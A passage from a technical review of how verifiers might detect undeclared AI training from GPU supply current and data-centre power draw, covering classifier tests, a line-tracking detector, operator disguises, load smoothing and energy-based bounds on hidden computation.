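A verifier would also have to apply the classifier to honest work that its designers had never recorded. In November, Kimpson (2026) tried this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by rebuilding the original and hardened classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and running them on new recordings of a much smaller language model, with 168 million parameters. The card was again an H200 NVL from the same provider.

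Both classifiers flagged all the openly conducted training and none of the decode, but their results differed for prefill and hidden training. The hardened classifier flagged every prefill recording as training, so a verifier using it would have accused an honest operator whenever the chip was reading prompts. The original flagged only 2.4 per cent of prefill, but it entirely missed one of the three runs in which training shared the chip with declared inference, and so would have let a real violation pass. As Kimpson points out, the verifier could not have known from either classifier which error to expect.

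The failure on prefill is surprising, since prefill was the only kind of inference in the original data and decode was new to both classifiers. Hardening may be part of the cause. Disguised training contains much inference, so a classifier that learns to flag it may also flag too much honest inference. The equipment also differed. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second without first filtering out faster signals, which distorts the spectrum above roughly 10,000 cycles a second.

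These results have their own weaknesses. On Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, Kimpson's rebuilt classifiers reached an accuracy of 91 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.891, noticeably below the published scores. The 100 per cent false-alarm rate cannot be taken as typical, because all the new prefill recordings came from a single run of one small model. Still, a verifier would constantly meet new models and different equipment, so a classifier that fails when they change is not ready for inspections.

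Kimpson also made 300 new recordings to Gargiulo and Kulp's design and fitted a new classifier to them. Its macro-F1 was 0.933, close to the original score, so the central finding holds when someone else repeats the experiment under similar conditions. The new classifier did no better than its predecessors on the other workloads. It flagged all the prefill and detected less than 1 per cent of the hidden run that the original had missed.

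### Other chips and larger runs

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a different type of chip. The closest is a planned project on the funding platform Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, which would fit six RTX 3090 gaming cards with a Rogowski coil, magnetic and temperature sensors, a thermal camera and microphones. Robi Rahman, who leads the project, has not yet reported results.

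Gargiulo and Kulp's method may work less well on new hardware. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, collected power readings from four types of NVIDIA card during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Both the size and the timing of the power pattern varied with the type of card. Fine-tuning steps on the H100 and H200 were shorter and more regular than on earlier cards, with steeper rises and falls in power. A classifier that ignores amplitude is unaffected by the difference in size, but several of Gargiulo and Kulp's thirty numbers measure timing, so they could still change with the card.

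The best evidence that a classifier could work on an unfamiliar card comes from the chips' own telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari fitted a classifier to eight types of card and tested it on a ninth. Whichever type they left out, the classifier labelled at least 99 per cent of undisguised work correctly. Classifiers fitted to a single gaming card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre cards. Fitting to a variety of cards therefore seems to matter a great deal, and Gargiulo and Kulp had only one. Rahman and Tajdari's result may not carry over to supply current, because telemetry also includes memory use, temperature and clock speed, which Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't measure.

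Their corpus also covers only one kind of model, as all seventeen are language models. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a detector fitted only to power readings from training Llama models. It recognised the training of Qwen, another family of language models, but the readings from training an image-recognition network were quite different from those of Llama. A verifier concerned with other kinds of AI would need recordings of those as well.

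Large training runs may also be harder to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, and for three models they reduced the number of batches between updates to fit a full cycle into five seconds. In production, a cycle can last tens of seconds, so many five-second recordings would contain no update. A longer recording would include one, but the update might take up so little of it that the thirty numbers hardly changed.

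Training on thousands of chips would change the signal in other ways. Developers often divide the update among the chips, which would shorten it on each one. Pauses to exchange data would also add a pattern that a single card never produces. The experiment can't show whether these changes would make training easier or harder to recognise. A verifier would also need a probe on every card it wanted to watch, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that real agreements will rarely allow such close access to the hardware.

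## Detecting a training run in a facility's power

A verifier without access to individual cards has to rely on the power draw of the whole facility. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tests whether one meter on the incoming supply could reveal a large training run. In the study, the operator declares that the facility serves models but uses most of its computing power to train one. The team simulated all the power readings because it had no measurements from a real facility.

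### Why training makes a line

A synchronous run makes the facility's power rise and fall at the run's cadence. This steady rhythm concentrates most of the variation at one frequency in the spectrum of the power readings, with smaller amounts at multiples of that frequency. A run with a cadence of one cycle a second (1 hertz, or Hz) produces a tall, narrow peak at 1 Hz, which engineers call a line.

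Inference has no such rhythm, because a serving system adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every decode step, which spreads the variation in power over a wide range of frequencies. Within the range that the team searched, the simulated inference varied more than the simulated training, but its peaks stood out about a tenth as much. A detector that looked for the most total variation would therefore pick out inference instead of training, so it has to measure how concentrated the variation is at particular frequencies.

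Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built the underlying model of training to study how data centres could destabilise electricity grids. Each simulated run repeats a cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power drops by an average of 30 per cent while they exchange data. In the detection study, one such run uses 90 per cent of the facility's computing power, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. In the honest version of the facility, inference replaces the large run and the eight small jobs stay.

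In practice the line's frequency would drift, because the chips wait for one another and one overheating card or congested network link slows the whole run. Production studies cited in the paper found that such faults cut throughput by tens of per cent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Ko and Zhu's model varies the length of each cycle at random but has no lasting slowdowns, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham added a drift that moves the cadence away from its usual value and gradually back. Over five minutes, this drift spreads the line across many neighbouring frequencies, so a test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can miss it.

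### Following the line

The team's detector is a line tracker, a method taken from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where the signal can also be a faint tone whose pitch changes slowly. It first computes a spectrogram, a series of spectra that each cover a short stretch of time called a frame. Five minutes of readings give 36 frames, each 16 seconds long and starting 8 seconds after the previous one. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

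The tracker then compares each bin with the median bin in the same frame:

L = ln(power in the bin ÷ median power in that frame)

L is 0 for a bin with typical power, 1 for a bin with 2.7 times that power and 3 for a bin with 20 times that power. Each frame has its own median, so L doesn't rise just because the facility gets busier.

Finally, the tracker looks for the best path through the spectrogram, with one bin in each frame. The score is

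V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j. The sum of L is high if the path stays on strong bins. The sum of |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| counts how many bins the path moves from frame to frame, and λ is the penalty for each bin of movement, which the team set at 1. "Max" means that the score is that of the best possible path. Dividing by N gives an average per frame, which makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

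Without the penalty, the path could jump to the strongest bin in every frame, and pure noise would score well. A path along a real line rarely has to move more than one bin at a time, and following the line adds more to its score than the penalties subtract. With λ at 1, a one-bin move offsets its penalty within a single frame if the new bin has at least 2.7 times the power of the old one.

There are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to try one by one, so the tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm. At each frame, it keeps only the best path to each bin and extends those paths to the next frame. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons in total and still finds the best path exactly.

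Even pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold score. The team set it at about 0.91 so that 1 per cent of simulated honest windows would exceed it. A perfectly steady line would reach that score if it were about two and a half times as strong as the median. The team's example inference trace scored 0.73.

### Detection rates and the meter they need

A fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of training runs in a five-minute window when the cadence was steady, 59 per cent when it typically strayed by 0.1 Hz, and 23 per cent at 0.4 Hz. The tracker detected every run up to 0.4 Hz of drift, and still detected 96 per cent at 1.5 Hz, a drift as large as the fastest cadence in the simulation. A near-optimal test, built for comparison and given the average spectrum of both kinds of facility, detected every run, so the tracker misses at most 4 per cent of what is detectable.

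Each of these rates comes from 200 simulated training windows and 200 honest ones. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate therefore represents two false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 3.6 per cent.

The verifier chooses how long each meter reading averages over. If the averaging time is τ seconds, a swing with frequency f keeps this fraction of its size:

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

A meter that averages power over τ seconds retains a fraction sin(πfτ)/(πfτ) of a swing at frequency f. At 0.9 Hz, a half-second average retains 70 per cent of the swing and a one-second average retains 11 per cent. At exactly 1 Hz, a one-second average removes the swing entirely. In the simulation, the tracker detected 94 per cent of runs with half-second averages and 32 per cent with one-second averages.

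The meter also has to report often enough. The tracker detected nearly every run with two readings a second, but only a third of them with one. At two readings a second, cadences above 1 Hz appear at the wrong frequency. For example, a cadence of 1.3 Hz looks like one of 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still detect these runs, because it only needs to find a line somewhere in its range. However, some meters filter out fast changes before they take a reading, which would remove those cadences altogether. Such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

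The wiring and power supplies between the chips and the meter could also weaken the signal. Equipment that removed half of the swing near the cadence reduced the detection rate by at most 2 percentage points, but equipment that removed at least 90 per cent of the swing near the middle of the range reduced the rate to between 45 and 63 per cent.

### Three false alarms a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest facility. If the windows were independent, such a facility would have a day without a false alarm only about once every 18 days. The verifier therefore needs a rule for judging the whole run.

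The paper's rule works like a series of fair bets against the operator's honesty. The verifier starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each window by

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

where p is the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high. A window that ranks in the top 1 per cent multiplies the stake by 5, and one at the top quarter leaves it unchanged. The lowest possible score halves it. At an honest facility the multipliers average 1, so the bets are fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000. The verifier raises the alarm at that point, which keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole run at or below 0.1 per cent, however long the run lasts.

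Five consecutive windows at the top 1 per cent mark would be enough for an alarm, because each contributes a factor of 5 and their product, 3,125, is above the alarm threshold. In 2,000 simulated days at honest facilities, the rule raised three false alarms, close to the two expected at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

Ville's guarantee applies only if honest windows are independent. At a real facility they may not be, since an unusual but permitted job could run for weeks and produce a high score in every window. Also, although the multipliers average 1, a typical honest sequence shrinks the stake by about 18 per cent per window, which leaves about a trillionth of a trillionth of it after a day. A training run that began in the second week would have to make up all the earlier losses before it triggered an alarm. The verifier could restart the test every day, but each facility would then have 365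 chances a year of a false alarm, or about one every three years. With 1,000 facilities, that is about one a day.

### What hiding costs

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested eight types of disguise that an operator might use, each at several strengths. They assumed the operator knows the detector and its threshold. The fixed-frequency test was easy to defeat, and one disguise hid training from it in 88 per cent of windows without slowing the training down. The tracker was much harder to evade.

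| Type of disguise | Lowest detection rate per five-minute window | Runs flagged within a day | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 76% | Not tested | 159% more time for the same training |
| Uneven work per step, costlier form | 45% | 100% | 267% more computation |
| Uneven work per step, cheaper form | 27% | 87% | 93% more computation |
| The six other types | 97–100% | Not tested | Not measured for most types |

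The cheaper form of uneven work is the main threat. The rule for whole runs flagged 44 per cent of these runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day, which left 26 of the 200 runs unflagged. In 25 of those, the verifier's stake had no tendency to grow, so this test would never flag them. A more powerful way to combine the possible paths raised the detection rate per window only from 28 to 36 per cent, so a better detector of the same kind would not solve the problem.

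The disguise requires extra computation because uneven steps make poorer use of the training data. With 93 per cent more computation, a run that would have taken three months takes almost six on the same chips. That delay might deter a company racing its competitors but not a state with spare chips. The team measured this figure on a model with 30 million parameters, trained on a single A100. When they tuned the training settings to suit the disguise, the extra computation fell to 81 per cent. Nobody has measured it for a frontier model, and it could be quite different. For the form of the disguise that needs more computation, a standard formula for training efficiency predicts an increase of 53 to 184 per cent, depending on the model, but the team measured 267 per cent.

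Dilution, one of the six other types, also needs a harder test. In the simulation, the team reduced the hidden run's share of the facility and gave that share to the small training and fine-tuning runs. Those runs have their own lines, so the tracker may sometimes have detected them instead of the hidden run. In a separate test, classifiers detected training every time when it made up half the load and unrelated work made up the rest. The team did not test a small training run inside a facility that mostly serves models, an arrangement many cheaters would probably prefer.

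### Simulated traces and innocent rhythms

The simulated training may be harder or easier to detect than real training. Ko and Zhu report that their traces resemble public ones, but they had no facility measurements to compare them with. Their average drop of 30 per cent is conservative compared with the 80 per cent that *EasyRider* reports for an H100, and deeper drops should make the line easier to find.

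The range of cadences is more worrying. The tracker searches for cycles that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but the swings of some large production jobs are tens of seconds apart. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports large steps in load every few seconds. In the trace that *EasyRider* uses to test its equipment, the largest dips come about every 22 seconds, so a 16-second frame doesn't contain a full cycle. The verifier could use longer frames to search for slower rhythms, but it would then have fewer frames for following a drifting line. The tests also leave out asynchronous training, in which the chips have no common cadence.

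The inference model has less support. Ko and Zhu didn't provide one, so the team wrote its own from published descriptions of how serving systems schedule requests, and has not checked it against measured power. The team deliberately made the simulated inference noisy to avoid overstating the detector's accuracy. Uptime Institute states that inference doesn't produce patterns like those of training, which supports the general assumption. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of test questions overnight, are probably exceptions, because they repeat similar calculations and could produce a regular pattern of their own. If such work is common, the real false-alarm rate will be higher than the simulated one.

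The team tested innocent rhythms directly. They built three classifiers that use more properties of the power trace than the tracker does, and all three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. Then they tried five loads that don't train a model:

- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals
- a program unrelated to AI that repeats in a training-like cycle
- an oscillation in a chip's power controller
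- a calculation of how to adjust a model's weights, without the adjustment
- a complete training step whose result the chip throws away

Every classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of the traces from each load as training. A better classifier would not help, because no detector can distinguish two loads with the same power trace from power alone. An alarm therefore shows that something at the facility draws power in the same pattern as training, and the verifier has to identify it by other means.

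The team measured the controller oscillation on a single A100, where the card's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The oscillation should matter less at a large facility, because the controllers on different cards aren't synchronized and their swings partly cancel. Across 10,000 cards, the combined controller swing would be about 100 times that of one card, while the swing from synchronous training would be 10,000 times that of one card.

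Gravitational-wave researchers have a similar problem with their instruments, and discard any candidate signal that matches a catalogue of known noise frequencies. A verifier could keep such a catalogue for each facility, but would need access to the hardware to compile it. A cheating operator who knew the catalogue's contents would also know which frequencies the verifier ignores.

Some facilities will also be allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, and these jobs produce real lines. To tell a permitted run from a forbidden one, the verifier would have to estimate how much computation the run used, and power readings can only loosely bound that amount.

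### Smoothing for the grid's sake

All these results depend on the swings reaching the meter. Many operators want to prevent that for reasons unrelated to any treaty. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes swings of tens of megawatts at Google's training clusters, which can repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. Power stations can't adjust their output that quickly. If the swings match the natural frequency of a turbine shaft or a long transmission line, they can also build up and damage equipment.

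Keeping the chips busy during pauses can smooth the load. Software can give them extra arithmetic, or firmware can stop their power from falling below a set floor. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, tests both. The software slowed training by less than 5 per cent. In simulation, a floor at 90 per cent of a chip's rated power raised total energy use by 10.5 per cent. That is the highest floor NVIDIA's GB200 allows, and the chip also needs room for brief peaks above its rating, so its power can still vary by at least 20 per cent of the rated figure. Google's software instead spreads the existing work more evenly, which cut the swings by nearly half and slowed training by less than 1 per cent. Judging by the simulated equipment that removed half the swing, smoothing of this strength would have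 little effect on the tracker.

The alternative is to store energy while the chips pause and release it while they compute. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods, recommends supercapacitors for swings shorter than a second, because they withstand constant charging and discharging but hold little energy. Batteries cover longer swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulated using both at the edge of a data centre. Together they reduced the frequency disturbance at the worst-affected generator from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz.

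A store of this kind can flatten the signal almost completely. In *EasyRider*'s design, a battery in each rack makes the draw from the grid follow the rack's draw gradually, at a speed proportional to the gap between them. The grid then sees this fraction of a swing with frequency f:

1 ÷ √(1 + (2πfT)²)

T is the number of seconds the grid's draw takes to close about 63 per cent of the gap. If T is ten seconds, 1.6 per cent of a swing that repeats every second reaches the grid, compared with about a third of a swing that repeats every 22 seconds. A sensitive meter might still detect what remains of the faster swing, but nobody has tested this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* leaves out any energy store large enough to flatten the load entirely.

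There is no public count of data centres that smooth their load, but in 2026 the practice appears to be spreading quickly among the largest. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a software smoother on a training cluster that spans a region of data centres. NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* calls batteries essential for large AI sites, though NVIDIA has a commercial interest in connecting those sites to the grid. Cyprus Mail's *Battery storage firms eye AI demand but face grid, supply hurdles* (2026) reports that the storage company Fluence is involved in data-centre projects totalling over 30 gigawatt-hours, and that Tesla sold xAI $430 million of storage in 2025. Those figures include batteries for backup power and peak demand, so they don't show how much storage smooths second-to-second swings in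 power.

Grid operators may soon make smoothing compulsory. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*, propose that no large computing site in Texas should vary its power by more than 10 megawatts within any five seconds. The limit would apply to swings between 0.1 and 55 Hz, which includes every frequency the tracker searches. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) shows that California's grid operator is also considering limits. A run could still be detectable under a 10-megawatt limit, which allows swings of 10 per cent at a 100-megawatt site and 1 per cent at a one-gigawatt site. Even 1 per cent is about twice the random error that the team assumed for each meter reading. But a site with a large enough battery can reduce its swings much further than the rule requires.

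The same concern about the grid may lead to more instruments. In May 2026, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, called on the owners of transmission lines to install continuous recorders at computing sites (*Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*). It also wants grid planners to ask what each site is for, including whether it does training or inference. Neither step is mandatory. The recorders would be on the grid's side of any battery, where the battery has already smoothed the signal.

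Storage also undermines the paper's conclusion that hiding a training run is expensive. An operator with a battery can hide a run without disguising the computation or slowing training. It must buy and maintain the battery and accept some energy loss, but if it already does so for the grid, hiding a run adds no cost and owning the battery would not be suspicious.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham reply that the verifier can move its meter to the chips' side of the battery, where the swings are still present. It can also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to keep the load flat. Either approach should work for one large battery at the edge of a site. However, Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, because it also protects the equipment between the racks and the grid. A 100-megawatt site with 100-kilowatt racks could have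 up to a thousand racks to meter. The verifier might manage with meters on a random sample, since every rack in a synchronous run has the same cadence, but it would need far more access than for a single meter on the supply.

Moving the meter does not help when the operator smooths the load by keeping the chips busy, because the chips' own power draw is then steady. An agreement could limit how high operators set the power floor, but operators control the firmware that contains the setting.

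## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

A detector that finds the rhythm of training does not measure how much training took place, because the rhythm is much the same whether a run lasts a day or three months. To check a threshold of 10^26 operations, a verifier has to convert a power reading into a number of operations.

An ordinary electricity meter can record the total energy a facility uses over weeks or months. Batteries can smooth out the fluctuations in power during a run, but they can't hide this total, because they have to draw all the energy they later release, plus some that they lose. However, the total doesn't show what kind of work the facility did. If two facilities each used a gigawatt-hour last month, one may have trained a model while the other served one to users.

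In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden computation an operator could run before total power draw looked too high for the declared work. In their worst case for an A100, the hidden computation is 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed on 16-bit numbers. A power meter alone therefore limits hidden computation only loosely.

### From workload to power, and back

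Predicting a chip's power from a known workload is fairly easy. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of card. On each type, power rose roughly in a straight line with the rate of computing, and the line's average error was about 10 per cent. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1 per cent. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EnergAIzer*, predicted the power of AI workloads without running them, with an average error of about 8 per cent on cards of the A100's generation.

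A verifier has to do the reverse and infer the workload from the power. Enskat and Wiesner's A100 results show why this is harder. With one example per batch, the card achieved 0.4 per cent of its peak computing rate and drew 189 watts. With 128, it achieved 28 per cent and drew 307 watts, so the computing rate rose about 70-fold while the power rose by only 62 per cent. With small batches, the card spends most of its time fetching data from memory, which uses a lot of power while the card does little arithmetic. Even two multiplications of the same kind can draw different amounts of power. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a card drew 197 watts for one and 236 for another because more of the first one's data was in its cache, a small store of fast memory.

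Baker and colleagues accept that there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation from power measurements. They suggest multiplying the power at each moment by the chip's efficiency, in operations per joule, and adding up the results. That efficiency depends on the workload, clock speed, temperature, cooling and wear on the chip. A verifier could narrow it down by assuming that the operator gets as much work out of each chip as the power and temperature limits allow, but an honest operator may sacrifice output to answer users faster.

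The verifier might have several options for each chip, such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was serving one. The operator would then show results that match one of the options. An operator with many servers could still choose options that understate the total number of operations, so Baker and colleagues would accept only combinations that make nearly efficient use of the hardware.

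### What an operation costs

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple relation:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power in watts, and F is the number of operations per second. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip would draw if it did no operations. The exchange rate r is the energy each operation adds.

This is the earlier formula, P = αCV²f + P₀, in a different form. If a chip completes n operations in each clock cycle, then F = nf. Substituting F/n for f gives

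r = αCV²/n

The clock frequency has dropped out, so a faster clock makes an operation cost more energy only through the higher voltage it usually needs.

The convenient unit for r is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. One pJ per operation comes to 312 watts at an A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations a second.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies by running the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. The table gives the ratio of the highest to the lowest energy per operation when only one factor changes.

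| What changes | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Where the data is stored | 1.04 |
| Voltage | about 1.5 (an estimate, not measured) |

The number format affects the energy per operation most because a circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers has far more parts to switch than one that multiplies 8-bit integers. Across all 60 combinations, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 pJ, a 25-fold range.

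A chip's power draw also depends on the values of the data it processes. Most of the energy goes into changing bits from 0 to 1 and back, so multiplying similar numbers repeatedly takes less energy than multiplying varied ones. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that an A100 multiplying pairs of large matrices drew about 239 watts when all the elements of each matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random. Power was two thirds higher with the random matrices, even though the card did 4 per cent fewer operations a second.

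Data values still affect speed on newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the values cut the time for one common type of multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 by 16 to 39 per cent. A plausible explanation is that varied data pushes the chip to its power limit, which slows its clock. The team did not record power or clock speed in that test, so the cause remains uncertain.

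The 4 per cent effect of memory is probably specific to the test. In a large matrix multiplication, the chip uses each number many times after fetching it, so the energy used for fetching is spread over many operations. Fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, and Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work that fetches more and calculates less. Enskat and Wiesner's smallest batches are work of this kind, and the A100 used about forty times as much energy per operation on them as on the largest, including overhead.

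The voltage figure comes from general knowledge of chips. Power management typically moves the voltage by about 10 per cent in either direction, and energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the energy used at the highest voltage is (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5, times that used at the lowest.

### One energy total, many workloads

The operator controls all four of these factors, and a power meter doesn't measure any of them. Even if the verifier knows that a card processed only 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

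Suppose a card uses 300 watts above its overhead for an hour, or 1.08 million joules. If each operation took 2.19 pJ, the card performed 4.9 × 10^17 operations, or 44 per cent of what it could have done at full speed. If each took 1.10 pJ, it performed 9.8 × 10^17, or 87 per cent. A more accurate meter could not distinguish these cases, because the energy is the same in both.

The verifier and the operator must also agree on whether to count the operations that chips repeat to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares 10^25 operations but its chips execute 1.5 × 10^25, so even an honest operator would seem to be hiding work. Kimpson and colleagues count every operation a chip executes, and count an 8-bit integer operation the same as a 32-bit one.

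### Deriving the bound

The hidden-compute bound, β, is the most hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The derivation assumes that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work really ran in the declared format. It uses these symbols:

- N is the number of operations the machine could do in the period at full speed in the declared format.
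- D is the number of declared operations, and h = D/N is the declared utilisation.
- H is the number of hidden operations.
- r_max and r_min are the most and the least energy that a declared operation could cost.
- r_hid is the least energy that a hidden operation could add.
- E_max and E_min are the most and the least overhead energy, and ΔE is the difference between them.

The first limit comes from energy. An honest operator could use as much as r_max D + E_max, so the verifier can't raise an alarm below that total. But the declared work and the overhead might have used only r_min D + E_min. The verifier has to allow for the possibility that hidden work used the difference:

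(r_max − r_min) D + ΔE

Each hidden operation uses at least r_hid of this energy, so dividing by r_hid gives the largest possible H. Dividing again by N expresses it as a fraction of the machine's capacity:

H/N ≤ sh + b

where

s = (r_max − r_min) / r_hid and b = ΔE / (r_hid N)

The term sh is the uncertainty about the declared work. It grows with h because more declared work adds more energy that the verifier can't account for exactly. It would shrink if the verifier learned how much energy the declared work uses, for example by rerunning some of it. The term b is the uncertainty about the overhead, which remains even when the operator declares no work.

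The second limit comes from capacity. The declared work occupies the machine for at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. Hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If it runs γ times as fast, then

H/N ≤ (1 − h)γ

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β for a given utilisation is the smaller of the two. The energy limit rises with h and the capacity limit falls, so β is largest where they meet. Setting sh + b equal to (1 − h)γ and solving for h gives

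h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

and putting this value back into either limit gives the worst case:

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

This formula holds when b is smaller than γ. If the overhead is uncertain enough to make b larger than γ, the worst case is an idle machine whose whole capacity is available for hidden work, and β* equals γ.

### The figures for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured each energy figure separately. The range for declared work, 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, comes from the 16-bit multiplications among the 60 combinations.

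To estimate the overhead, they measured idle cards in five states, from a cold card before any program had started to one that had just finished heavy work. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing for a 5 per cent meter error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, a spread of 41.2 watts.

To bound hidden work, they needed to know how much energy one more operation adds. Dividing total energy by total operations would overstate this, because it would include the energy the card uses when idle. They therefore added different amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how the energy rose. It rose almost exactly linearly, by 0.53 pJ per operation, with a lower statistical limit of 0.51 pJ. The bound depends on this minimum energy per operation being right, but doesn't require power to follow the same straight line for all kinds of work.

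An A100's published peak for 8-bit integers is twice its peak for 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2. The rest is arithmetic:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The worst case occurs at a declared utilisation of 42 per cent, which would not look suspicious, since large training runs commonly achieve about half of peak. At that utilisation, an honest card could draw up to 388.5 watts, while the declared work and the overhead might need only 204.2. The remaining 184.3 watts would be enough for 361 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 pJ each, or 1.16 times the card's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion. The hidden operations can exceed that capacity because they use a format that runs twice as fast.

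In a measured demonstration, hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy limit, so the worst case under the conditions tested is between 0.41 and 1.16.

### What the meter adds to an inventory

To apply the capacity limit, a verifier needs to know how many chips there are, how fast they can run and how much declared work they did, but it doesn't need a meter. The table compares the two limits for an A100.

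| Declared utilisation | Energy limit (needs a meter) | Capacity limit (needs an inventory) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without a meter, the worst case would be 2, on a machine the operator declares idle. The meter lowers it to 1.16. The meter helps only at utilisations below 42 per cent. Above that, the declared work leaves so little spare capacity that the energy limit has no effect.

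A meter is therefore most useful for checking that idle chips are idle. A particular reading can also rule out more hidden computation than β implies, because β allows for the highest reading that an honest operator could produce. If a supposedly idle card draws 65 watts and its minimum overhead is 59.8 watts, at most 5.2 watts can be going to hidden computation. That is enough for about 10 trillion operations a second, or 3 per cent of the card's 16-bit peak.

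### Ten thousand cards

At full speed on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 A100s can perform about 8.1 × 10^24 operations in a 30-day month. If β* is 1.16 for every card, a verifier with only the power readings and the declared work could not rule out another 9.4 × 10^24 hidden operations a month. At that rate, the hidden work would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about one month and 10^26 operations in just under eleven months.

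At the demonstrated level of 0.41, the hidden work would take about two and a half years to reach 10^26. Both times are inversely proportional to the number of cards, so with 100,000 A100s they would be about one month and three months.

These figures assume that the bound for a single card holds for every card in a facility. Kimpson and colleagues leave the case of many cards open, partly because the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among cards and number formats. The cards also share cooling and power equipment, whose consumption adds uncertainty to a facility's reading.

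### Why the worst case may be too high

The hidden operations that use 0.51 pJ each multiply matrices of zeros, which changes very few bits. They would still count under a treaty based only on the number of operations, but they produce nothing useful, so nobody can train a model with them.

To see how much energy useful work might take, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit integers. Each additional operation used 2.54 pJ in one version of the test and 3.21 pJ in the other, about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros. Replacing 0.51 in the formula with the lower confidence limit, 2.53 pJ, reduces β* to about 0.40. The 2.53 pJ figure comes from two arrangements of a single layer, which was processing text rather than training, so it isn't a minimum for all useful computation.

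The formula also combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues do not show that a card can achieve all three in the same period. If it can't, the true bound is lower than 1.16.

Published peak speeds overstate the available capacity too. In their own tests, the A100 reached 247 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 308 trillion on 8-bit integers, so the 8-bit format was only 1.25 times as fast. With those speeds, β* is 0.91.

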